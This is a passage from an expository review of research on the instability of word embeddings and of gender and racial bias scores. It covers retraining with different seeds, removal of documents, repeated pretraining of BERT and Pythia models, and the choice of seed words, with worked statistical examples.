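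The two papers' findings are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* found that the rarest words were less stable, but also that stability varied surprisingly widely among words of medium frequency. Words with 100 to 200 occurrences were often unstable. A low count is therefore a reason for caution, but a higher count does not prove that a word's neighbours are reliable.

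### Grammatical class and meaning

The same regression gave large weights to part of speech, but most of the contrast comes from numerals, which kept 47 per cent of their neighbours on average. Verbs and adjectives kept 31 per cent, nouns 30 per cent and pronouns 29 per cent. Punctuation marks kept the fewest, at 22 per cent. The words in bias tests are mostly nouns, adjectives and pronouns, so part of speech gives little reason to trust one such word over another.

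Hellrich and Hahn found that English words with more senses in WordNet, a lexical database, were more stable, even though a word's single vector has to combine all its senses. They attribute this to frequency, since rare words usually have few recorded senses. The differences were smaller among frequent words, and the number of senses mattered less in German.

Concrete nouns were somewhat more stable than abstract ones in general English. Pierrejean and Tanguy used concreteness ratings from 1 to 5, which measure how far people can experience a thing through their senses. They found a correlation of −0.16 between concreteness and variation in both the British National Corpus and the web collection. "Kitchen", "wife" and "grandmother" kept most of their neighbours, while "legacy", "realization" and "coverage" did not. This is mildly reassuring about the family words that gender bias tests often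 use as seed words, but less so about the abstract ideas that the tests compare them with.

The pattern did not hold in the scientific papers. In computational linguistics, "carrot", "turtle" and "umbrella" varied a lot because they occur only about 100 times each, mainly in example sentences. Abstract technical terms such as "recall" and "precision" were very stable. A word's stability depends on what a corpus's writers use it for, so words that are stable in general English may not be stable in court opinions.

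The nouns in MEN, a standard test that compares vectors with human similarity ratings, are highly concrete, averaging 4.6 out of 5. Good results on this test are therefore mostly evidence about concrete words, which tend to be stable anyway.

### Close competition between neighbours

Pierrejean and Tanguy (2018) found in *Predicting Word Embeddings Variability* that a word's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour was one of the best predictors of its variation. The thesis *Word Embeddings* explains in detail why distances to neighbours matter so much. It reports on more than 10,000 models trained on Wikipedia in seven languages, with at least 128 runs for each combination of language, method and way of sampling the documents.

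Over 128 runs on shuffled text, the cosine similarity of two words usually followed a bell curve. For "cat" and "dog" in English, the first three runs gave 0.6805, 0.6840 and 0.6782. Such small shifts matter only when candidates are almost equally close, as they were for "momentum" in word2vec models:

| Candidate | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | Predicted chance of being nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
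| inertia | 0.650 | 0.010 | 87% |
| momenta | 0.633 | 0.011 | 12% |
| kinetic | 0.621 | 0.009 | 1% |

If "inertia" had a mean of 0.750 and the same standard deviation, it would rank first in nearly every run. The top of the list would look stable, even though the cosines varied as much as before.

The thesis tests how far this explains neighbour lists in general. It calculates how often each word's nearest neighbour would stay the same if every cosine in the embedding had the same standard deviation, so that words differed only in the gaps between their candidates. The result correlated with actual agreement between runs at 0.97 or more in nearly every combination of language and method. In these shuffled runs, then, the overlap of neighbour lists mostly reflects how crowded a word's surroundings are rather than how far its own vector moves. The correlation might be weaker when the documents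 change, because some words depend far more than others on a few documents.

Neighbour studies are limited in what they can show about bias because bias scores don't depend on neighbour rank. A target word's score may be steady or cross zero whether or not its neighbour list is stable.

As an alternative, the thesis compares a word's cosines with all other words in two models and takes the typical difference. Averaged over words in the Portuguese Wikipedia, the typical difference between two models was as follows:

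| Method | Fixed order | Shuffled | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.014 | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| GloVe | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| fastText | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.052 |

FastText is a variant of word2vec that builds each word's vector from those of its letter sequences, such as "cha" and "hai" in "chair". It varied more than the other methods when the documents stayed the same and less than the others when they changed, possibly because when a word loses some of its occurrences, other words with the same letter sequences still contribute to its vector. GloVe was the least stable method under the bootstrap. The ranking of methods in each column was the same in all seven languages.

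Shuffling the documents more than doubled the variation of word2vec in this table, which seems to contradict Antoniak and Mimno. The software may be the reason, since Hellrich and Hahn note that some implementations assign the starting vectors by a fixed procedure. If the program used here does so, its fixed-order runs would show too little of the variation due to chance, and shuffling would reveal variation that has little to do with the order.

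### Training methods and fixed random seeds

Hellrich and colleagues compared methods on three corpora: 28 million words of American English from the 2000s, 550 million words of news, and 1.7 billion words of Wikipedia. They trained ten models for each method, first on identical text and then on random samples containing just under two thirds of the documents. They measured stability as the Jaccard similarity of nine models' lists of ten neighbours, leaving out each of the ten models in turn. A word missing from any one of the nine lists was excluded from the shared set, so the figures are lower than a comparison of two models would give.

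| Method | American English, same text | American English, resampled | News, same text | News, resampled | Wikipedia, same text | Wikipedia, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGNS | 0.288 | 0.091 | 0.652 | 0.452 | 0.488 | 0.501 |
| GloVe | 0.808 | 0.330 | 0.679 | 0.461 | 0.666 | 0.486 |
| PPMI, random discarding | 0.324 | 0.198 | 0.654 | 0.571 | 0.714 | 0.604 |
| PPMI, fractional counts | 1.000 | 0.329 | 1.000 | 0.635 | 1.000 | 0.651 |

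PPMI with fractional counts, which involves no randomness, scores a perfect 1.000 on identical text but only 0.329 on resampled American English, the smallest of the three corpora. The test used the 1,000 most frequent words, which should be among the easier cases. The score may have dropped partly because each selection contains less text, but a drop this large suggests that the results also depend on which documents are chosen, as Antoniak and Mimno found.

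A fixed random seed makes SGNS repeatable too, but in a less useful way. Suppose "inertia" is the nearest neighbour of "momentum" for 87 seeds out of 100, "momenta" for 12 and "kinetic" for one. A researcher who happens to fix one of those 12 seeds will find "momenta" every time, and so will anyone who repeats the work with the same code. Hellrich and Hahn call this "faux reliability", useful only for testing, and Hellrich and colleagues warn that a fixed seed acts as a bias in every analysis that uses it. Publishing the seed still helps others check the calculation.

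On tests of word similarity and analogies, PPMI with fractional counts was about as accurate as SGNS and more accurate than GloVe, so its stability did not come at the expense of quality. GloVe was highly stable on the smallest corpus, but its accuracy was poor. Its correlation with human ratings on one common similarity test was 0.41, compared with 0.55 for SGNS and 0.59 for PPMI with fractional counts.

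Changing a single training parameter within a method can also have a massive effect on a word's neighbours, as Pierrejean and Tanguy (2018) found in *Towards Qualitative Word Embeddings Evaluation*.

### The subject, size and language of the corpus

*Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* found that two models shared far more neighbours when their texts came from the same collection. The combined *New York Times* text also matched its individual sections better than the European Parliament proceedings did, although the proceedings contain almost 20 times as many sentences. A historian with a small archive therefore cannot expect to improve the evidence by adding a lot of unrelated text, because any extra examples of a word would show how other people used it.

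Larger corpora usually gave more stable results, with exceptions. SGNS was less stable on Wikipedia than on the news corpus, which is a third the size. Among Pierrejean and Tanguy's four collections, the largest had the highest variation, 22 per cent. Its vocabulary was about 184,000 words, compared with 22,000 to 32,000 in the others, so many more words could appear among a word's 25 nearest neighbours. Adding text makes a given word more stable by providing more examples of it, but may also introduce new words that could become its neighbours.

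Stability also differs between languages. Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2020), in *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages*, studied Wikipedia in 40 languages and the Bible in 97. For Wikipedia, they drew five samples of 100,000 sentences per language and measured how much each word's ten nearest neighbours overlapped across samples. With GloVe, average stability ranged from 0.58 per cent in Korean to 2.46 per cent in Vietnamese. These figures are very low, probably because the samples are small and the averages include words with as few as five occurrences. Burdick and colleagues also found that stability rises when samples share more sentences, which is another reason not to compare percentages from studies that resample differently.

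Stability also varied with grammar. Languages that use many prefixes and suffixes tended to have less stable embeddings, while languages without grammatical gender tended to have more stable ones. This is probably because a language with many word forms has fewer examples of each form. German has "Lehrer" for a male teacher and "Lehrerin" for a female one, so each form occurs less often than "teacher" would in the same amount of English. This matters for studies of gender bias because their target words are often occupations.

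The statistical support for this is weaker than the regression's close fit suggests. The regression explained 96 per cent of the differences in stability, but it used 97 grammatical properties to describe only 37 languages, which makes a close fit easy to obtain. When Burdick and colleagues predicted each language from the other 36, the average error was 0.62 percentage points, compared with 0.86 from guessing the average. The improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.060).

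### Effects on the predictions of other systems

*Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (Leszczynski, May and colleagues, 2020) tested whether unstable vectors affect the systems that use them. The researchers trained embeddings on two versions of Wikipedia collected about a year apart, trained a classifier on each embedding, and counted the test items on which the two classifiers disagreed. In sentiment analysis, where the classifier decides whether a sentence is positive or negative, adding 1 per cent more text to the embedding's training data could change 15 per cent of the predictions.

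Giving each vector more memory, through more dimensions or more precise numbers, reduced the disagreement. Each doubling of memory lowered it by about 1.3 percentage points on average, but the benefit levelled off at around 1,000 bits per word. An ordinary vector of 100 numbers at full precision already takes 3,200 bits, so most researchers would gain little from adding more.

Leszczynski and colleagues also checked which measures of change in an embedding best predicted disagreement between classifiers. The overlap of neighbour lists predicted it well, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 across three tasks and three training methods. A measure similar to the one *Word Embeddings* recommends did much worse, with correlations from −0.40 to 0.56, but unlike the thesis's measure, it did not first scale the vectors to equal length. The two findings are compatible because Leszczynski and colleagues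 averaged over 1,000 words to compare whole embeddings, and neighbour overlap can be a good summary of an embedding even if it is a poor guide to how far any one word's vector has moved.

Further training can compensate for some of the instability. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* used word2vec vectors in a system that labels parts of speech and let the system adjust them during training. The system changed the vectors of less stable words more, and it reached 95.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.0 per cent when the vectors stayed fixed. Leszczynski and colleagues kept their vectors fixed, so they might have measured less disagreement if their classifiers had been able to adjust them.

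## Whether bias scores change when the model is retrained

Most of the retraining experiments described so far compared neighbour lists or single similarities. Du and colleagues tested bias scores directly, training embeddings 32 times for each combination of three corpora and two methods. Most gender bias scores changed little with the random seed, but different formulas for the score often gave conflicting results. Other researchers have found much larger changes after removing a few well-chosen documents, and in language models such as BERT.

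### Design of the reliability study

Du and colleagues took their approach from measurement theory, which psychologists use to judge tests and questionnaires. They examined whether bias scores agree across random seeds (test-retest reliability), across scoring rules (inter-rater consistency), and across words that stand for the same idea (internal consistency).

Two of their corpora contain all posts and replies from 2014 on the Reddit forums AskScience and AskHistorians, which they put at about 158 million and 137 million tokens. The third, WikiText-103, is a collection of high-quality Wikipedia articles. They give its size as 527 million tokens, but the 103 in its name stands for 103 million, so their figures may count characters instead of words. Even if they do, their AskHistorians corpus would be about six times the size of the one Antoniak and Mimno used.

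The researchers trained SGNS and GloVe 32 times each on every corpus, changing only the random seed between runs, for a total of 192 models. They kept most of the programs' default settings. As a check, they also retrained SGNS on AskHistorians with shorter vectors and with fewer passes through the text, which changed the values but not the overall pattern.

They represented gender with 23 word pairs from earlier studies, such as "he" and "she", "uncle" and "aunt", and "john" and "mary". They scored five lists of target words: 320 occupations, a separate list of 76 occupations, 230 adjectives, 10,000 frequent English words, and the full vocabulary of each corpus. The two longest lists show whether the results hold beyond the words that bias researchers usually choose.

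### Three scoring rules

The first rule is the simple bias score, cos(w, m) − cos(w, f) for a gender pair (m, f).

Relational inner product association (RIPA) instead multiplies the target vector by the difference between the two gender vectors, after scaling that difference to length 1:

RIPA(w) = w · (m − f) / ‖m − f‖

In the invented example from the first section, the vectors are (0.60, 0.80) for "nurse", (0.96, 0.28) for "man" and (0.28, 0.96) for "woman". The simple score for "nurse" is −0.136 and the RIPA score is −0.141. If the vector for "nurse" were twice as long, the simple score would stay the same and the RIPA score would double to −0.283.

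The neighbourhood bias metric (NBM) looks at the target word's 100 nearest neighbours and counts how many lean each way on the simple score:

NBM(w) = (masculine neighbours − feminine neighbours) / 100

A word with 30 masculine and 70 feminine neighbours scores −0.40. A neighbour that barely leans towards "she" counts as much as one that leans strongly.

### What the intraclass correlation compares

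Du and colleagues measured agreement between runs with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). For each target word and scoring rule, they arranged the scores in a table with a row for each of the 23 gender pairs and a column for each of the 32 random seeds. With n rows and k columns, the coefficient is

ICC = (MS_R − MS_E) / [MS_R + (k − 1) MS_E + (k/n)(MS_C − MS_E)]

MS_R measures how much the gender pairs differ, MS_C measures how much the average score differs between runs, and MS_E measures the remaining variation. The ICC is close to 1 when the gender pairs give very different scores and each pair gives nearly the same score in every run. By a common guideline, values below 0.5 are poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. This version of the ICC estimates the reliability of a single run, which is the relevant case because most researchers train only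 one model.

The ICC compares the effect of the random seed with the effect of the gender pair, so it can differ greatly between two words whose scores vary by the same amount. The following scores are invented.

| Target word | Gender pair | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | he, she | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| A | father, mother | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| A | uncle, aunt | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
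| B | he, she | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| B | father, mother | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| B | uncle, aunt | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Averaged over the three gender pairs, the bias scores for both words are −0.020, −0.017 and −0.023 in the three runs. Yet the ICC is higher for word A (0.98) than for word B (0.36), only because word A's gender pairs disagree more.

A high ICC for a target word therefore means that the random seed affects its scores less than the choice of gender pair does. The word's average score may still be close to zero or change sign between runs. Du and colleagues also calculated an ICC for each gender pair, with the target words as rows. This ICC is more useful for ranking occupations by gender, because it shows whether the differences between words persist across runs.

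### Results across random seeds

Most target words and most gender pairs had an intraclass correlation (ICC) above 0.6 with all three scoring rules. The results were similar for both training methods and all three corpora. A researcher who measures the gender bias of a common occupation in a model trained on a corpus like these will probably get a similar score after retraining with a different random seed.

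Rare words were less reliable. In the SGNS models of WikiText-103, only one of the 10,000 frequent words (0.01 per cent) had an ICC below 0.5, compared with 0.1 per cent of the full vocabulary. Du and colleagues advise researchers who need infrequent words to check those words' reliability before drawing conclusions.

They also used a regression to examine why some target words had more reliable scores than others. The best predictor was how little the word's vector moved between runs, measured after rotating the models into alignment. Scores also tended to be more reliable for more frequent words and words with shorter vectors. The training method accounted for 18 per cent of the variation and the corpus for only 1 per cent, but these shares are imprecise because the study covered only two methods and three corpora. The choice of scoring rule hardly affected agreement between runs.

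The study covers only gender, which may be an easy case because words such as "he" and "she" are very common. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested a wider range of biases in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 20 word2vec models on news and Wikipedia text, changing only the random seed, and ran WEAT on each. All 20 models scored between 76.2 and 76.7 per cent on a standard analogy test.

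The gender associations were strong in every model, but the effect on the three tests of racial bias varied substantially, and its statistical significance often depended on the random seed. These tests typically use first names to represent racial groups, and names are much rarer than pronouns, which may explain the difference. D'Amour and colleagues note that different biases might be unstable in models trained on other text. Reliable gender scores in one corpus therefore do not show that scores for race, age or religion are reliable.

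### Disagreement between scoring rules

The scoring rules agreed poorly with each other. For this comparison, Du and colleagues first averaged each score over the 32 models, so random seeds contribute little to the disagreement. They then used another version of the ICC, with the s scoring rules as columns:

ICC = (MS_R − MS_E) / [MS_R + (s − 1) MS_E]

The coefficients were low for most target words and most gender pairs in every corpus. But the rules' scores for target words were highly correlated: 0.92 between the simple score and RIPA, 0.90 between the simple score and NBM, and 0.84 between RIPA and NBM.

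Both results can be true, partly because a correlation ignores scale. Suppose one rule gives three words scores of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, while another gives them −1, 0 and 1. The correlation is 1, but the ICC is only 0.20 because the second rule's scores are ten times as large. The actual rules also differ in scale. NBM can range from −1 to 1, simple scores are usually much smaller, and RIPA scores grow with the length of the target vector.

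Du and colleagues mention "normalised magnitude", which suggests that they put the scores on a common scale first. If so, scale cannot be the whole explanation. The two statistics also involve different comparisons. The correlations compare different target words, and two rules can both score "nurse" as more feminine than "engineer". The ICC for a target word compares only that word's scores across its 23 gender pairs. Suppose that, after rescaling, one rule gives "nurse" −1.2 with "he" and "she", −1.0 with "father" and "mother", and −0.8 with "uncle" and "aunt", while a second rule gives the same three values in reverse order. The average score for "nurse" is −1.0 under both rules, but the pair that shows the most bias under one rule shows the least under the other.

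The choice of rule therefore matters little for a claim that one list of occupations is more masculine than another, if the difference is large. It matters more for claims about a single word or the size of a bias. Even a correlation of 0.84 leaves about 30 per cent of the variation in one rule's scores unexplained by the other, which is enough to reorder words with similar scores or change the sign of scores near zero. A score of −0.14 from one rule is also not comparable with −0.14 from another.

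Agreement between lists of the most biased words can look much higher. In *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*, Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020) compared two bias metrics on posts from TheRedPill, a Reddit forum with many hostile posts about women. For each metric, they listed the 300 adjectives most biased towards women and the 300 most biased towards men. The Jaccard similarity between the two metrics' lists was 0.857 for women and 0.864 for men, so each pair of lists shared about 277 of 300 words.

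This figure compares two formulas applied to one embedding, so it is not evidence that the lists would stay similar after retraining. The formulas are also closely related. Ferrer and colleagues average each group's seed words into one vector and take the difference between a word's cosine similarities to the two vectors. The alternative, which they took from Bolukbasi and colleagues, measures how far a word lies along a gender direction. Jaccard similarity does not account for the order or the values within each list, and two metrics are most likely to agree on words with extreme scores. The result is compatible with low agreement among Du and colleagues' three rules.

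### Agreement within a word set

Researchers often average the scores of several target words to measure bias in a concept, such as "poetry", "dance" and "novel" for the arts. Du and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, a standard statistic for questionnaires, to check whether such words behave alike. For a set of t words,

α = [t / (t − 1)] × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σ_X²)

Here σᵢ² is the variance of word i's bias scores over the 23 gender pairs, and σ_X² is the variance of the words' total score. If all the words' scores rise and fall together from one gender pair to the next, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the words' variances, and alpha approaches 1. If the scores vary independently, alpha is close to 0. Values of 0.7 or more usually count as acceptable.

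Du and colleagues tested six sets of eight words from Caliskan and colleagues: one each for mathematics, science, career and family, and two for the arts. Most sets reached an alpha of 0.7, as did the 23 gender pairs taken together as a set. The results varied with the corpus. The mathematics words were consistent in AskScience, where users discuss mathematics, but in AskHistorians their alpha was low and depended heavily on the training method and scoring rule. In WikiText-103, the family words were much more consistent than the mathematics words. A word list that works well in one corpus may therefore be a poor measure of the same concept in another.

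An acceptable alpha doesn't guarantee that the words in a group lean towards the same gender. Suppose three gender pairs give "poetry" scores of −0.06, −0.04 and −0.02, which lean towards women, and "drama" scores of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, which lean towards men. Alpha is 1 because the two words' scores rise together from pair to pair, but the average of all six scores is zero, which doesn't describe either word.

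Alpha also increases with the number of items. If all the items vary equally, eight words reach an alpha of 0.7 with an average correlation of only 0.23, and 23 gender pairs reach it with an average correlation of only 0.09. The gender pairs could therefore score well as a set even if individual pairs disagreed widely.

### Why neighbour lists change more than bias scores

Reliable bias scores can be consistent with the unstable neighbour lists that Antoniak and Mimno found, because the experiments changed and measured different things. Du and colleagues changed only the random seed, and their corpora were larger. Antoniak and Mimno worked with about 3 to 20 million words, and their word similarities varied most when they also resampled the documents. Du and colleagues say that scores should also agree across different samples of the data, but they did not test this.

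A neighbour list can look much less stable than a bias score even when the same cosines change by the same amount. Suppose the words ranked six to ten on the list for "nurse" have cosines from 0.611 down to 0.607, and the next five have cosines from 0.606 down to 0.602. In a second run, the cosines of the first group fall by 0.005 and those of the second group rise by 0.005. The two groups trade places, so half of the top ten is new and the Jaccard similarity of the two top-ten lists is only 0.33.

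Suppose that in the first run the cosine of "nurse" is 0.280 with "he" and 0.420 with "she", which gives a bias score of −0.140. If retraining raises the cosine with "he" by 0.005 and lowers the cosine with "she" by 0.005, the score becomes −0.130. This is the largest change that shifts of this size can produce, and "nurse" still leans clearly towards "she". The vectors for "he" and "she" are similar, so when "nurse" moves, both cosines tend to change in the same direction, and these changes partly cancel out in the score. Averaging over several gender pairs usually reduces the change in the score further.

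A score computed from a word's neighbours, such as NBM, can still be stable. Replacing ten of a word's 100 neighbours changes its NBM score by at most 0.20, and not at all if the new neighbours have the same mix of leanings as the old ones. In Du and colleagues' regression, NBM was almost exactly as reliable across random seeds as the simple score.

By the same arithmetic, a bias score of −0.008 is unreliable because it can become positive when the word's two cosines shift by 0.005 in opposite directions, even if its neighbour list stays the same. Two shifts of 0.061, the typical change under the bootstrap for word2vec models of the Portuguese Wikipedia, could reduce a score of −0.140 to −0.018 if they went in opposite directions. A historian with a few thousand documents therefore cannot rely on Du and colleagues' results to tell whether a bias would appear in a different sample of them.

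### Removing documents

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) examined how much a WEAT result depends on particular documents. They used about 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 (nearly a billion words) and about 29,000 Simple English Wikipedia articles (17 million words). They ran two WEAT tests, one comparing science and arts words with male and female words, and the other comparing musical instruments and weapons with pleasant and unpleasant words.

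They first trained ten GloVe models on each full corpus with different random seeds. The table gives the mean WEAT effect size and its standard deviation.

| Corpus | Science and arts, by gender | Instruments and weapons, by pleasantness |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 1.14 ± 0.12 | 1.32 ± 0.06 |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 0.96 ± 0.15 | 0.11 ± 0.21 |

The gender effect is many times larger than its standard deviation in both corpora, so changing the random seed is very unlikely to reverse it. The effect for instruments and weapons in Wikipedia is only half its standard deviation. If the results follow a bell curve, about three runs in ten would have the opposite sign.

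The most direct way to measure an article's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the effect changes:

contribution of an article = bias with the article − bias without it

Retraining the embedding 1.4 million times, leaving out a different article each time, is impractical, and the effect of one typical article is smaller than the random difference between two training runs. Brunet and colleagues therefore estimated each article's contribution without retraining. They subtracted the article's word pairs from the GloVe count table, calculated how the vectors of the WEAT words would change to fit the new counts if all the context vectors stayed fixed, and recomputed the WEAT effect size with the adjusted vectors.

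To check the estimates, the researchers removed sets of articles and retrained five models for each set. The predicted and actual effects agreed closely, with r² of at least 0.985 for both tests in both corpora. Removing the 1,000 *New York Times* articles (0.07 per cent of the collection) that contributed most to the gender effect reversed it, so that science words lay closer to female words and arts words to male words. In the small Wikipedia corpus, removing ten articles reduced the gender effect by 40 per cent.

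Word2vec showed the same dependence as GloVe. When Brunet and colleagues trained word2vec models without the 10,000 most influential *New York Times* articles, less than 1 per cent of the collection, the gender effect fell from 1.35 to 0.11. Performance on a standard analogy test did not change significantly, so a researcher who checked only the general quality of the vectors would not notice the change in the gender effect.

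Random removals had little effect. Only two of the 36 randomly chosen sets gave a significantly different result, about as many as chance would produce at the 5 per cent level. Each *New York Times* set contained 10,000 articles. The gender effect therefore doesn't depend on having every article, so a few accidental gaps in a newspaper archive should not matter.

But gaps in real archives are rarely random. Many of the articles that strengthened the gender effect were about male scientists, including several obituaries of astronomers. One that weakened it was "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky". An archive without obituaries or the science section could produce a noticeably different result. The random sets also left more than 99 per cent of the articles in place, whereas a bootstrap sample omits over a third, so they are little guide to how the effect would vary under the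 bootstrap.

Astronomy appears so often because "astronomy" was the rarest science word in the test, just as "hers" was the rarest female word. WEAT gives every word in a set the same weight, even if its vector was learned from few occurrences. A few articles can greatly change a rare word's vector, which shifts the average for the whole set. Brunet and colleagues found that the rarer a test word was, the more its position changed when they removed influential articles (r² = 0.83 with the logarithm of frequency). Even with a corpus of nearly a billion words, a bias score can be unstable if it depends on a word that is rare in that corpus.

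Searching for the test words would not find all of these articles, because some of the most influential contained none of the science or arts words, only related words that affected the vectors indirectly. Brunet and colleagues also tried ranking articles by their effect on a PPMI table. Removing the ten highest-ranked Wikipedia articles lowered the gender effect by only 4 per cent, a tenth of the reduction from their own method.

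### Retraining language models

Chance also affects the training of newer language models. Developers first train a model on a large body of text (pretraining) and may then train it further on a particular task (fine-tuning). In both stages, the random seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new parts of the model. Most published studies of these models test only one pretrained copy, because repeating the pretraining is expensive.

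BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, learns by filling in missing words. Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, pretrained five copies of its smaller version and five of its larger one. They tested each copy on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two collections of examples that pair a stereotype with an alternative. The score is the percentage of examples in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability, so 50 means no preference. For the smaller version, the means and standard deviations across the five copies were as follows.

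| Test | All examples | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 57.1 ± 2.8 | 54.4 ± 4.7 | 58.2 ± 2.5 | 68.9 ± 8.0 |
| StereoSet | 57.4 ± 0.7 | 54.8 ± 1.1 | 59.1 ± 0.7 | 51.8 ± 2.8 |

The overall scores were fairly stable across the five retrained copies of the model, but scores for some categories ranged from almost no preference to a clear one. On many examples, three copies preferred one answer and two preferred the other. On religion, CrowS-Pairs showed a strong preference for stereotypes, while StereoSet showed almost none. More training runs could not resolve that disagreement, because it comes from what the tests measure.

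Aribandi and colleagues also ran a version of WEAT for sentences, which places the test words in simple sentences such as "This is a nurse". The effect was often positive in some copies and negative in others. Sometimes it also changed within a single copy, depending on whether they used the vector for the whole sentence or the word. Copies of a given size performed about equally well when fine-tuned on ordinary language tasks. For example, their accuracy in judging whether film reviews were positive varied by only 0.3 percentage points.

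D'Amour and colleagues studied systems that people might use. They pretrained a large version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task, giving 100 systems for each task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. If a system rates "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", it associates doctors with men. For each system, the researchers compared these associations with the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics.

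The gender correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all 100 systems performed about equally well on the task. In a second task, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy ranged only from 96.0 to 96.5 per cent. Earlier researchers had found correlations of 0.31 to 0.55 among different types of pronoun system, so changing the random seed made about as much difference as changing the type of system. Systems fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy tended to have similar correlations, so part of the variation existed before fine-tuning.

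Variation of this size makes it hard to tell whether a method for reducing bias works. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 copies of BERT pretrained with different random seeds and used them to test one such method. They trained each copy further on text with male and female pronouns randomly swapped, and built a pronoun-resolution system on each copy before and after this extra training. Their bias score was the correlation, across 60 occupations, between each system's handling of pronouns and US labour statistics.

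Before the treatment, the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the random seed, while accuracy stayed near 62.6 per cent. Afterwards, the score ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. A researcher who compared an untreated copy scoring 0.1 with an unrelated treated copy scoring 0.4 would conclude that the treatment made the bias worse. Sellam and colleagues had both versions of all 25 copies, so they could compare each copy before and after the treatment. The average bias score fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001).

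They calculated this p-value with a procedure they call the Multi-Bootstrap. It draws 25 copies of the model with replacement, separately draws 60 occupations with replacement, and computes the average result. After 1,000 repetitions, the spread of these averages reflects uncertainty about both the training runs and the test items.

A second comparison shows why both sources matter. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new models entirely on the altered text and compared them with the models that had received only the additional training. The new models' average bias score was 0.064 lower. This difference appeared highly significant when they resampled only the models (p = 0.005), narrowly missed the usual threshold when they resampled only the occupations (p = 0.053), and was not close to significant when they resampled both (p = 0.132).

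In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied models that, unlike BERT, generate text in the way chatbots do. The models came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The researchers combined 45 new training runs with five existing ones to obtain ten random seeds for each size. Even the largest model is tiny by current standards, a limit they attribute to computing costs. They also mention ten runs of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but its developers have not released the intermediate copies saved during training.

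Training was largely stable by most measures. Average accuracy was similar across random seeds, and only two of the 50 runs looked abnormal. But individual answers were much less consistent. Agreement with a reference run, measured with Cohen's kappa, settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a four-option question with chance agreement of one in four, this means a run gave the same answer as the reference run about five times in eight.

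Gender bias measures also varied widely between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that unreliable tests, with too few or badly written items, cause this variation, rather than real differences in bias. Small tests are part of the problem. The religion category of CrowS-Pairs has only 105 examples, so each one counts for almost a percentage point of the score.

The number of examples in CrowS-Pairs does not explain all the variation that Aribandi and colleagues found between copies of BERT. If each copy had independently favoured the stereotypical sentence with a probability of 57 per cent on each of the 1,508 examples, the total scores would have had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. It was 2.8, though an estimate from five runs is imprecise. Some copies seem to favour stereotypical sentences more than others across many examples. This could reflect a difference in bias, or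 in how the copies respond to something else the stereotypical sentences share, such as more common words.

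## How the choice of seed words changes a bias result

Retraining a model shows whether a bias score depends on chance or on particular documents, but it doesn't test the word lists, which stay the same in every run. A poor list can give almost the same score in 20 models and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers usually represent an idea by several words so that no single word decides the result, but the result still depends on which words they choose, how they pair them and what idea they decide the words stand for.

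In *Bad Seeds* (2021), Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias, traced where the words came from, and tested many of the sets on news, Wikipedia articles and book reviews.

### Where the lists come from

| Source of the words | Papers using it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| The corpus under study | 7 |
| Earlier research on bias | 7 |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 |
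| The researchers' own selection | 5 |
| Dictionaries and similar resources | 3 |
| Crowd workers | 2 |
| Government population data | 2 |

Many papers combine several sources, so the numbers add up to more than 18. Every source has risks. Words from psychology have already been used in tests on people, but they may be rare in a historian's corpus or have a different meaning there. Lists of names from the US census may not suit text by writers from other countries. Crowd workers can supply current stereotypes, but they can also introduce their own prejudices.

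The papers often give no reason for their choice of seed words. Antoniak and Mimno found some lists only in program code, and they found contradictory versions of the list for more than one project. They never found the full list for one paper.

### Lists that contain the stereotype

Some seed lists already contain part of the association the researcher wants to test. Empath, a text-analysis tool from 2016, has a list of 41 words for domestic work that includes "mom" and "mum" but neither "dad" nor "father". If a researcher uses this list to test whether words for women lie closer to housework than words for men do, the test is partly circular, because "mom" should lie closer to "woman" than to "man" in almost any corpus.

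A few words can distort the average bias score more in a short list than in a long one. Suppose "mom" and "mum" each have a bias score of −0.30 and all the other words score zero. The average would be −0.015 in a list of 41 words and −0.075 in a list of eight.

The 25 unpleasant words that Caliskan and colleagues used in WEAT include "jail", "prison", "poverty" and "cancer". If newspapers often report on poverty and imprisonment among African Americans, African-American names may lie close to these words even when the reporters are sympathetic. The score would then mix the writers' attitudes with the conditions they describe. Empath's list for ugliness includes "fat", "chubby" and "wrinkled", so a text that mentions old people's wrinkles would count as calling them ugly.

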